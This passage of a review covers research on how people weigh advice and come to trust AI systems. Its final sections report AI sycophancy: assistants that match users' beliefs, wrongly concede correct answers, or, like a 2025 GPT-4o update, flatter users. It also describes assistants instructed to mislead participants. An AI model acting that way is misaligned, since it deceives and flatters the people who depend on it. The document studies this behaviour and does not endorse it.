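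Participants might have made up new reasons for the answer they believed was theirs. To check, the researchers asked another group to answer as quickly as possible, and the weight was still only 0.22. This is a weak test, because people still took 5.4 seconds per answer instead of 6.3, which is enough time to think of a reason.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be cautious about what others tell them, because other people's interests may differ from their own. They reach this view mainly by ruling out other explanations, and none of their four experiments varied the adviser's interests.

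Underweighting advice seems to depend on already having an opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who had not first formed an estimate made better use of other people's estimates, though they felt less confident in the result. The judge-adviser task requires an initial judgment, so it may produce some of the underweighting it is used to measure.

### Advice near to and far from the person's estimate

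Yaniv's other two studies varied how far the advice was from the participant's estimate. In one, software picked real estimates from a pool of 120 for each question. Near advice was an average of 24 years from the participant's estimate, and far advice 94 years. In the other, the software generated advice by shifting the participant's own estimate up or down by 15 to 75 years. The table gives the average weight of advice.

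| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates, more knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates, less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Artificial advice, more knowledgeable half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Artificial advice, less knowledgeable half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

More knowledgeable people gave distant advice less weight in both studies. Less knowledgeable people did so only with artificial advice.

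Half of the artificial advice pointed towards the truth and half pointed away from it, at the same distances from the participant's estimate. Participants gave a weight of about 0.34 to advice that pointed towards the truth and about 0.28 to advice that pointed away from it. Agreement cannot explain this difference. Yaniv attributes it to participants being able to remember more evidence for the helpful advice, which would mean they knew things that their first estimates did not fully reflect.

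It can be rational to give advice less weight the further it is from one's own estimate, because agreement can be evidence of the adviser's accuracy. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is*, show that this can be so when people know their own competence better than the adviser's. Suppose the errors in a person's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 years, and the adviser's errors have a standard deviation of either 10 or 40 years, with equal probability. If the advice is 10 years from the person's estimate, there is a 70% chance that the adviser is the more accurate kind, and the advice deserves a weight of 0.37. If it is 40 years away, that chance falls to 8% and the weight to 0.09.

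Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that very near advice also gets little weight. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and then received advice that differed from their estimates by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5%. When the advice was closest, students kept their original answer about 80% of the time. The weight of advice rose steeply and then slowly declined as the advice moved further from their estimates. Yaniv's three broad categories could not have shown the initial rise.

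The students still used the near advice, in that it made them more confident. In the researchers' fitted curve, the gain was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the advice was 5% away. When the advice was more than 35% to 40% away, confidence did not rise detectably. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in different foods, produced the same pattern.

The researchers had told the students that their adviser ranked 7th out of 100 earlier participants, but software generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by a set percentage. It was reasonable for students to feel more confident when a skilled adviser seemed to agree with them, but the advice contained no new information about the right answer.

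Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, showed that this kind of confidence can come with lower accuracy. People estimated the calories in foods and then saw three other people's estimates. Some sets were drawn from the pool at random, while others contained estimates chosen for being close to the participant's own.

Suppose an orange has 60 calories and the participant guesses 100. Three independent estimates drawn at random might be 40, 65 and 115, which bring the average of all four to 80. Three estimates chosen for being close to the participant's guess might be 90, 100 and 110, which leave the average at 100. Participants were more accurate with the independent estimates but more confident with the similar ones. A 2008 conference abstract by the same researchers reports that participants knew on each trial how the estimates had been selected,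 so telling them that the consensus was artificial was not enough to prevent the higher confidence.

People who consult only like-minded sources get a set of opinions selected for agreement. But disagreement does not always discourage people from seeking advice. *Seeking advice* reports that advice far from people's own estimates led them to ask for more opinions when they could.

### Political agreement and an unrelated task

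Agreement on one subject can also affect whom people consult about another. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had Americans alternate between responding to political statements and judging whether coloured shapes were "blaps". After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four sources. They believed the sources were earlier participants, but software generated the responses. For the shapes, participants also learned whether they and the source had been right.

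Participants then judged 120 more shapes without feedback. Each time, they chose which of two sources to consult. Someone with no preference would choose each source 25% of the time.

| Agreed with participant on politics | Right about shapes | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) | Chosen, Experiment 1 | Chosen, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75 | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 69 | 30% | 27% |
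| 20% | 80% | 63 | 24% | 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 56 | 13% | 18% |

The ratings are from Experiment 1, which had 97 participants in this phase; Experiment 2 had 101. In both, participants chose accurate sources more often than inaccurate ones, and politically similar sources more often than dissimilar ones. They also rated the similar source that was guessing as more competent than the dissimilar source that was accurate (p = .011 and .031). They consulted the similar source that was guessing more often too, but this difference was significant only in Experiment 1 (p = .038, against .11 in Experiment 2).

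Every source agreed with the participant on about half of the shapes, so that agreement cannot explain these preferences. The correct answers were random, so participants could only guess.

The experiment made politics easier to notice than accuracy. Participants saw each source judge only 20 shapes, and an accurate source got about 16 right while a guesser got about 10. The political difference was twice as large, since like-minded sources agreed with participants on about 16 of 20 statements and the others on about 4. Just before rating competence, participants also had to pass a test of which sources were more similar to them, and more than a third failed and did not continue. They took no such test on accuracy. The size of the political effect may therefore be specific to this design.

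Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged financial assets, saw someone else's judgment and then learned the outcome. Participants gave the other person considerable credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, but hardly any for correct ones they had disagreed with. If people discount an adviser's successes in this way, feedback will not fully remove the advantage of an adviser who agrees with them.

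### Jaquiery and Yeung's nine experiments

Jaquiery and Yeung studied how people choose advisers when agreement and accuracy concern the same questions. They analysed data from 360 people, each of whom took part in one of nine experiments. Participants first worked with two advisers in separate blocks. Then, on each new trial, they made an initial judgment and chose which of the two would advise them.

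Three experiments used the dots task without feedback. The other six used questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, three with feedback during the learning phase and three without. In four of the six, participants judged whether an event, such as Roger Bannister's four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year, and in the other two they placed a marker on a timeline. Participants got to know each adviser over 60 trials in the dots task, but only 10 or 15 in the dates task.

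For each task, the researchers compared three pairs of advisers:

- **Accuracy.** One adviser was right on 80% of trials and the other on about 60%. Their mistakes were independent of the participant's, so the better one also agreed with participants slightly more often, by 8 points for dots and 4 for dates.
- **Agreement.** For dots, these were the two equally accurate advisers already described, with agreement rates of 77% and 52%. For dates, one adviser agreed on 80% of trials and the other on 59%, and the agreeing one was right slightly less often (67% against 71%).
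- **Agreement against accuracy.** In the dots task, one adviser agreed on 80% of trials and was right on 63%, and for the other these figures were reversed. On the timeline, the agreeing adviser's answers were on average 4 years from the participant's and 16 from the truth, and the accurate adviser's were the opposite.

The table shows how often participants chose the adviser named on the left, with 95% confidence intervals.

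| | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, over less accurate | 57% (52–61) | 45% (33–57) | 67% (57–78) |
| More agreeing, over less agreeing | 61% (57–65) | 63% (53–73) | 52% (42–62) |
| Agreeing, over accurate | 46% (38–54) | 51% (39–64) | 17% (8–25) |

Without feedback, participants preferred the more accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task. They were right about only 59% of dates, so they could infer little about an adviser's accuracy from agreement, and they had only 15 trials with each adviser. Feedback raised the share choosing the more accurate adviser from 45% to 67% (p = .005).

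Participants without feedback preferred the agreeing adviser in both tasks (p < .001 for dots and .013 for dates). Those with feedback had no detectable preference (p = .65). However, the difference between the two dates groups, 63% without feedback and 52% with it, was not significant (p = .14), so these results do not establish that feedback removed the preference. They are compatible with feedback lowering it by 25 points or raising it slightly. An experiment would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the observed size, and these groups had 35 and 39.

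### A direct choice between agreement and accuracy

Jaquiery and Yeung expected people without feedback to choose the agreeing adviser over the accurate one, but found no average preference in either task. With feedback, people overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser, and the effect of feedback was clear (51% against 17%, p < .001).

This is hard to explain if people simply count agreements. In the dots task, the agreeing adviser's agreement rate was 17 points higher, twice the lead that was enough to make people prefer the more accurate adviser in the first pairing.

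The result makes more sense if people take their own confidence into account. Under the confidence rule, they learn nothing about the adviser from agreement on a guess. Suppose again that participants are right on 90% of the trials that seem clear and 50% of those that feel like guesses, with equal numbers of each. The table compares how much the dots advisers would seem to differ under each rule.

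| Dots advisers | Lead from counting agreements | Lead under the confidence rule | Share choosing the adviser in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, over less accurate | 8 points | 6 points | 57% |
| More agreeing, over less agreeing | 26 points | 8 points | 61% |
| Agreeing, over accurate | 18 points | 2 points | 46% |

Under the confidence rule, the agreeing adviser loses most of its advantage because it agreed just as often when participants were wrong as when they were right, so many of its agreements came when participants were unsure. The rule predicts a preference so slight that the experiment would probably have missed it. Jaquiery and Yeung also point out that people expect less agreement from others when they are unsure themselves, so an adviser who kept agreeing may have made participants suspicious.

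*Psychology of advisor choice*, from Jaquiery's thesis, raises the possibility that people simply like agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate. That would explain why they chose the agreeing adviser over an equally accurate one but not over a more accurate one. Without feedback, though, they would first have to detect the difference in accuracy, perhaps by using their own confidence.

Participants who chose the agreeing adviser in the dots task gave up useful help. While participants were getting to know the advisers, the accurate adviser raised the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points and the agreeing adviser lowered it by 1.

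### Differences between individuals

An average close to 50% can mean that nobody has a preference or that people have strong preferences in opposite directions. When participants chose between an agreeing adviser and an accurate one, some always chose the agreeing adviser, some always chose the accurate one, and the rest fell in between. In the dots task, the share of trials on which each participant chose a given adviser had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, compared with 14 to 16 for the other two pairs of advisers. If everyone had chosen at random on each of the 30 trials, the standard deviation would have been only 9.

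Some people may therefore value agreement and others accuracy. But some of those strong preferences could be arbitrary, because a participant who cannot tell the advisers apart may settle on one for no good reason and stay with it. Differences in how often an adviser happened to agree with each participant did not significantly predict how strongly that person preferred the agreeing adviser (r = −0.20 for dots and 0.18 for dates without feedback). This is weak evidence, because the researchers deliberately kept those differences small.

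There is good evidence that people, on average, prefer advisers who agree with them when they get no feedback and the advisers are about equally accurate. This does not show that a typical person would choose agreement over accuracy, and it does not reliably predict what any particular person will do. Researchers would have to give the same participants several new pairs of advisers to find out whether some people consistently favour agreement. Jaquiery and Yeung could not check this because each person took part in only one experiment.

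## Learning how reliable an AI system is, with and without feedback

In most experiments on choosing advisers, participants believed the advice came from other people. With AI models, too, people who know nothing else about a model tend to rely on it more if it has agreed with them. Once they learn how accurate it is, accuracy seems to matter more than agreement.

### Agreement with a model of unknown accuracy

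The first of Lu and Yin's three experiments on speed dating used three models, which matched the majority's judgment on 40%, 70% or 100% of 20 dates. Each model was right on 14 of the dates, as was the majority. The 301 participants could earn a bonus for accuracy but did not learn the outcomes. They then judged ten dates on which people feel unsure, and all three models made the same predictions for those dates.

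Participants' own first answers matched the models on 45%, 67% and 90% of the 20 dates. On the next ten dates, people who had seen the most agreement had a switch rate about half a standard deviation higher than those who had seen the least (p = .004). They had also guessed that their model was more accurate, and rated it more competent and reliable. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong.

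The third experiment kept agreement roughly constant and varied how sure people were. Each of four models agreed with the majority on eight of 12 dates and disagreed on four. Some participants saw most of the agreements on dates that people feel sure about, and others saw most of them on dates people feel unsure about. The disagreements varied in the same way. Lu and Yin predicted that agreement on sure answers would raise reliance and that disagreement on sure answers would lower it, but they found neither effect overall. Disagreement on sure answers lowered the switch rate only among people whose agreements had also come on sure answers (p = .002).

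Participants' estimates of accuracy suggest why. Those who agreed with the model on answers they were unsure of thought it was less accurate, but they also thought they were less accurate themselves. Reliance varied with the difference between the two estimates, so someone who doubts a model may still defer to it if they doubt their own judgment more.

In this experiment, agreement with the model averaged 8.3 dates in one group and 6.6 in another, so Lu and Yin dropped everyone who had agreed with it on more than eight. That removed 94 of 402 people, probably more from some groups than from others. As a result, the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

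In Fogliato and colleagues' study of arrest predictions, agreement barely affected reliance but did affect people's self-confidence. Among participants who got no feedback, those whose predictions the tool had matched on five of ten hard cases rated their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those it had matched on one. Going from five matches to nine added another 0.17 points, which could be chance. The researchers detected no effect among participants who got feedback, but they did not report a direct comparison of the two conditions, so this does not establish that feedback removed the effect.

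Agreement may therefore raise people's trust in a tool, which should make them switch more often, and also their trust in themselves, which should make them switch less. If both happened here, the effects could have cancelled out.

### Telling people how accurate a model is

Lu and Yin's second experiment used the same dates with 466 new participants. On the first 20 dates, the models matched the majority 50% or 80% of the time and were right 50% or 80% of the time. Before the last ten dates, participants saw their model's accuracy on the first 20. The researchers expected agreement to still affect reliance, but only accuracy had a clear effect, of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

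Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those it had agreed with less often switched slightly more, though this could be chance (p = .17). Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves. That doubt would have been reasonable, because once people know a model's accuracy, how often it agrees with them is evidence of their own accuracy. Someone who matches an 80% accurate model on half the dates must be right on 30% to 70% of them, while someone who matches it on 80% must be right on at least 60%.

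Participants still rated the 80% accurate model as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more. Agreement can apparently still affect how people rate a model after it stops affecting how they use it. The experiment also had no control group without the accuracy figure, and its agreement rates were closer together than in the first experiment. The experiment is good evidence that stating a model's accuracy matters, but weaker evidence that doing so makes agreement irrelevant.

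Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, also disclosed the AI's accuracy. Their participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and picked the one they believed. They then saw an AI's pick and could switch to it. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three out of five, and told some participants how many it got right.

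| AI's accuracy | Participants' own accuracy | Switched, accuracy unknown | Switched, accuracy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% |

The last two columns give switches as a share of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed.

Participants who did not know their AI's score relied on all three AIs about equally. Agreement could not have helped them judge their AI's accuracy, because they would have agreed with each AI on 34% or 35% of transcripts if their mistakes were independent of the AI's and split evenly between the two wrong contestants. They seem to have used a general expectation instead, since on average they thought the AI was right about 60% of the time, whichever one they had. Disclosing the score lowered reliance on the two AIs that were right less often than that and made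 no detectable difference for the one that was right about that often.

Participants who knew how accurate the best AI was still underused it. It was right on 60% of transcripts and they were right on 37%, so they should have switched to its answer every time they disagreed with it, but they switched only about a third of the time. They were about 60% confident in their own picks, so they probably thought the AI was no more accurate than they were.

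The accuracy figure in this study was for the same transcripts that participants judged. A developer's published accuracy usually comes from other cases, which may be easier or harder. A figure from a small sample is also imprecise. If a model is right on 80% of cases in the long run, its score on 20 of them has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Lu and Yin warn that people who rely only on such a figure may ignore useful evidence from their own agreements and disagreements with a model.

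### Feedback after each answer

In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) gave some participants feedback after each case. In two experiments, 800 and 711 participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had wanted a second date. Some also saw which factors had influenced the AI.

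Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, less consistent effects. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more was sensible, but the benefit was small. Among people who saw no explanations, the AI's advice cut the average error by 18.5% with feedback and 14.6% without.

Participants also gave the AI less weight on the next couple if they had moved towards its estimate and then learned that their own first estimate was better. Even a good AI will sometimes be further from the truth than its user, so this reaction can make people less accurate. The analysis was exploratory. Because everyone worked with the same AI, the study shows that feedback can raise reliance on a good system, but not that it helps people tell a good system from a bad one.

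In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, feedback instead lowered reliance. Among participants whose answers had matched the tool's least often, final answers in the second phase agreed with the tool 66% of the time for those who had received feedback in the first phase and 76% for those who had not. The tool had been right on only about half of the hard cases, which made up two thirds of the first phase. Feedback seems to raise reliance on systems that do better than people expected and lower it on systems that do worse.

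### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested this with conversational assistants in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. The assistant was right on all, half or none of the four opening questions, but in every case it agreed with exactly two of the participant's answers. It then contradicted the participant's answer to the fifth question, so the share of people it persuaded is a switch rate.

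The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a final question participants felt very unsure about. The third, with 420 students, used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always defended a wrong answer. It also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. In the fourth, 263 people recruited online talked to either an AI or another participant, and all received feedback.

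| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
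| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The assistant's record made a large difference with feedback (p = .005 in Experiment 1 and p < .001 in Experiment 3) and no detectable difference without it. Feedback also significantly changed the effect of the record when tested directly (p = .027 between the first two experiments and p < .001 within the third), so the conclusion does not rest on comparing a significant result with a non-significant one.

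Even with feedback, people did not adjust fully. In Experiment 1, 61% of people accepted the final answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with a chance rate of about 40%. Someone who had noticed the pattern could have taken the assistant's disagreement as a sign that their own answer was right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it. Experiment 4 fits this conclusion, since the AI persuaded 83% of the people it contradicted in the first conversation, before it had any record. Experiment 3 fits less well, because feedback lowered the switch rate for the always-wrong assistant by 27 points but raised it for the always-right one by 29. In the first two experiments, where people were unsure, switch rates were already near 90%, so a good record could not raise them much. Feedback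 also showed participants that two of their most confident answers were wrong, which may have made them more willing to defer to an assistant that had been right.

The always-right assistant's record was a good reason to trust it. But its final answer in Experiment 3 was wrong, and that trust led two thirds of participants to give up a correct answer they had been 95% sure of.

### Why people without feedback did not learn

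The results without feedback are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. In Experiment 3, with about 50 people in each group, the true difference could lie between about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong assistant and 10 points in favour of the always-right one. That range still excludes a gap close to the 46 points found with feedback. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone switched, which could have hidden a difference. But the shift in participants' confidence also differed by only 1.5 points, compared with 31 in Experiment 1.

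The questions explain much of this failure to learn. Jones and colleagues chose ones that people often get wrong. For example, only 19% of a pilot group knew that when someone in a canoe floating in a swimming pool drops a rock into the water, the water level falls. In the first two experiments, participants were right on 49% of the questions, so they could have learned almost nothing about reliability from agreement with their own answers. High confidence was hardly a better guide, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong.

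The table shows how many of four initial answers each assistant would match on average, if the researchers had not controlled agreement.

| Share of the person's answers that are right | Always-right assistant | Always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 70%, as in the dots task | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 55%, as for confident answers here | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 50%, as the researchers arranged | 2 | 2 |

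Four conversations would be plenty for people who were right on 90% of the questions, and would give even those who were right on 70% a useful hint. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that by controlling agreement and confidence, they may have blocked the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung found. The null result shows that people do not adjust their reliance when neither agreement nor confidence indicates how reliable the AI is, but they may still be able to adjust it without feedback in other conditions.

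The record was also short. A real assistant is rarely right or wrong every time, and it is hard to tell from four cases whether one is right on 60% or 80% of questions. But someone who uses an assistant for months has many more chances to notice a mistake.

### Resistance to false claims

Participants could still learn from what the assistant said. When it defended a wrong answer, 94% of its conversations contained a false statement, compared with 7% when it defended a right one. Participants seem to have noticed some of these falsehoods. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 82% of the participants it contradicted when it argued for the truth and 60% when it argued for a falsehood (p = .002 across the four experiments). On the final questions where truth varied, the figures were 81% and 78%.

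Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points with people who were 90% sure. As confidence rose, people who were right became much harder to persuade, but people who were wrong remained fairly easy to correct. Truth had no advantage with one-line hints in Experiment 3, which suggests that the arguments matter. Part of the effect may come from the AI conceding, which it did in 8% of conversations where it had to defend a falsehood and almost never otherwise.

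This resistance gave participants a small clue about the assistant's reliability. In Experiment 2, the always-right assistant persuaded people on 83% of the opening questions where it disagreed with them, and the always-wrong one on 53%. Assuming participants kept the two answers that the assistant supported, they ended up agreeing with the always-right assistant on about 3.7 of the four questions and with the always-wrong one on about 3.1. Yet on the fifth question they followed both equally often.

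Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the assistant was unreliable. That would be reasonable after a single unresolved disagreement. It also means someone can reject several of a system's false claims and still be just as easy to mislead on a subject they know less about.

### Hints, human advisers and ratings

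The hints in Experiment 3 stated an answer without giving reasons. They persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, however, people also learned which hints to follow. Jones and colleagues did not detect a difference in how strongly the track record affected responses to hints and conversations (p = .57), though a secondary analysis of confidence pointed to a larger effect in conversations (p = .049). Much of what people learn from feedback may therefore be that a source tends to be right, which they can learn without any rapport with it.

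The human advisers in Experiment 4 gained little from a good record. They were other participants, each assigned an answer to defend, and many struggled even when that answer was true. They said something false in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. A bad explanation may cancel out the credit an adviser would otherwise get for being right.

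Participants were not told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and 53% of those who had talked to a human thought it was an AI. Human advisers were about equally persuasive whether participants thought they were human or AI. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of conversation more than attitudes to people and AI, and it does not show that people prefer machines.

After the last conversation, participants rated their adviser from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for the first two experiments.

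| | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Likelihood of following it in real life, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of following it in real life, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Even without feedback, people thought that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes (p < .01). They could not tell the half-right assistant from the always-wrong one, and their stated willingness to follow each of the three did not differ reliably. In Experiment 3, people's ratings of how often the assistant was wrong depended on its record only when they had feedback. So some evidence suggests that participants noticed more than their reliance showed, but it is inconsistent.

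People rated the assistants after the final conversation, so the ratings may also reflect what happened there. Someone who has just accepted an assistant's answer may rate the assistant more kindly. With feedback, people gave the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7, even though 61% had just taken its advice on a question they knew little about.

In Experiment 4, participants recognised that AI and human advisers who were always right had made fewer mistakes than those who were right half the time. A perfect record raised participants' rated willingness to follow the AI's advice from 4.0 to 5.4. For human advisers, the rating rose from 3.8 to 4.3, which could be due to chance.

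People were poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. After four errors with feedback, they thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The second explanation was true. The difference matters because a system that makes honest mistakes may still be reliable on other subjects, while one instructed to mislead may be most persuasive where it does the most harm.

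### Feedback in ordinary use

The feedback in these experiments was quick, clear and always correct. Some everyday uses come close to that. Ahn and colleagues give the example of asking a voice assistant about the day's weather, where the user soon finds out whether the answer was right.

People often learn the outcome of an AI's advice too late for it to help them judge the system's reliability. Someone who takes advice about a diet, a career or a long-term investment may use the system hundreds more times before learning how the first decision turned out. An outcome can also be hard to interpret. If an AI rewrites a job application and the employer rejects it, the advice may have been bad, or another candidate may have been stronger. Many historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer. Jones and colleagues add that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do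 not already know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice.

Sometimes a decision prevents people from seeing whether the AI was right. Lu and Yin point out that a college never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done. Suppose an AI recommends 60 of 100 applicants, the college admits exactly those, and 50 of them do well. The college sees that the AI was right about 83% of the students it admitted. If 25 of the 40 rejected applicants would also have done well, the AI was right about only the other 15, and its accuracy across all 100 applicants is 65%. The college could discover this only by admitting some applicants against the AI's advice.

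## AI systems whose answers follow the user's opinion

A diagnostic model usually gives its answer without knowing what the doctor thinks. But chatbot users often state their opinion in the question, and a sycophantic system fits its answer to that opinion. The answer then depends on the user's view as well as on the facts, so agreement between the user and the system is weaker evidence that either is right.

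Suppose an AI would be right on 80% of cases if it never saw the participant's answer, and its mistakes would be independent of the participant's. But on some cases it repeats the answer of the participant, who is right 70% of the time.

| Cases where the AI copies | Agreement rate | AI's accuracy | Participant is right, after agreement | Participant is right, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
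| None | 62% | 80% | 90% | 37% |
| Half | 81% | 75% | 78% | 37% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% | Never disagrees |

The more the AI copies this participant, the more often it agrees and the less accurate it becomes, so someone who judges it by agreement will trust it most when it is least accurate. Agreement from an AI that always copies is no evidence that an answer is right, but a participant who takes it for an independent opinion will become 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. Disagreement is as informative as it would be from an AI that never copies, because this AI disagrees only when it is not copying.

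Copying the user can also make an AI more accurate. If the user is right on 95% of cases, an AI that is 80% accurate on its own would reach 95% by repeating the user's answers, but it would then be of no use to the user.

People who know their own accuracy can treat a higher rate of agreement as a warning sign. Our participant is right on 70% of cases, so even a perfect independent adviser would agree with them on only 70%. If the AI agrees on 81%, it either shares some of the participant's mistakes or copies their opinions. Asking the same questions without revealing an opinion can help tell these apart, because shared errors will remain. Copying will stop unless the system remembers the user's views from earlier conversations.

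### Why a source gains by confirming what people believe

Economists have studied this problem in newspapers. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that a source can gain by slanting its reports toward what its audience already believes, even if the audience wants only the truth. Readers who are unsure how good a source is reasonably think better of it when its reports match their beliefs.

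A simplified version of their model uses two kinds of source, and the audience thinks they are equally likely. An excellent source always knows the truth and reports it. An ordinary source has evidence that is right 80% of the time, and wants the audience to think it is excellent. The audience is 70% sure that the answer is "left" and never finds out whether that is correct.

If both sources report honestly, the excellent one will say "left" with probability 0.70 and the ordinary one with probability 0.62. After hearing "left", the audience should put the chance that the source is excellent at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62), or 0.53. After hearing "right", it should be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38), or 0.44. An ordinary source with evidence for "right" therefore does better by saying "left". The temptation grows with the audience's confidence:

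| How sure the audience is of "left" | Source is excellent, after "left" | Source is excellent, after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.28 |

If the audience never suspects any slant, the ordinary source will always answer "left" and will be right 70% of the time, the same as an AI that copies the user's opinion.

A more sophisticated audience expects some slant and gives less credit for "left". The ordinary source's incentive to slant disappears once it says "left" as often as the excellent one, 70 times in 100. To do that, it must say "left" on 8 of the 38 occasions when its evidence points to "right". This lowers its accuracy from 80% to 78% and gains it nothing, because its reputation is now 0.50 whichever answer it gives. It can't credibly promise to stop, because an audience that expected honesty would again reward it for saying "left".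 In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, bias can therefore leave everyone worse off.

Feedback gives a source more reason to be honest, because one exposed mistake proves that it is not excellent. An ordinary source that wants the highest reputation on average does best by reporting honestly if the audience learns the truth more than about 38% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when people get independent evidence of the truth. They also expect competition between independently owned outlets to reduce bias, since one outlet's report can expose another's slant. A second chatbot offers less protection if the user tells both the same opinion.

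A newspaper has to choose one slant for all its readers, whereas a chatbot can give each user a different answer.

### Training on human preferences

An AI system can learn to follow the user's opinion without anyone intending it. In a common training method, human raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, then adjust the AI so that its responses score higher. If raters cannot check an answer and treat agreement with their view as a sign of quality, training will reward agreement.

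The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

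All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answers. The evidence that preference training caused the sycophancy was mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased in Claude 2 during this training, but the model was already sycophantic at the start. In another test, using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy.

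On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it said, this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can give an answer a thumbs-up as soon as they have read it, often long before they could discover that it was wrong.

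User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Researchers at Meta have since questioned whether human raters generally favour agreement (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user who needed correcting, because agreeing with a correct claim is no fault. They examined three sets of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that set, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable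 one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second set and 1.5 in the third.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in one set and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in another.

This weakens the idea that raters simply want flattery, but preference training could still produce sycophancy. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. People make the same mistake when they keep treating agreement as a sign of accuracy after it has stopped being one.

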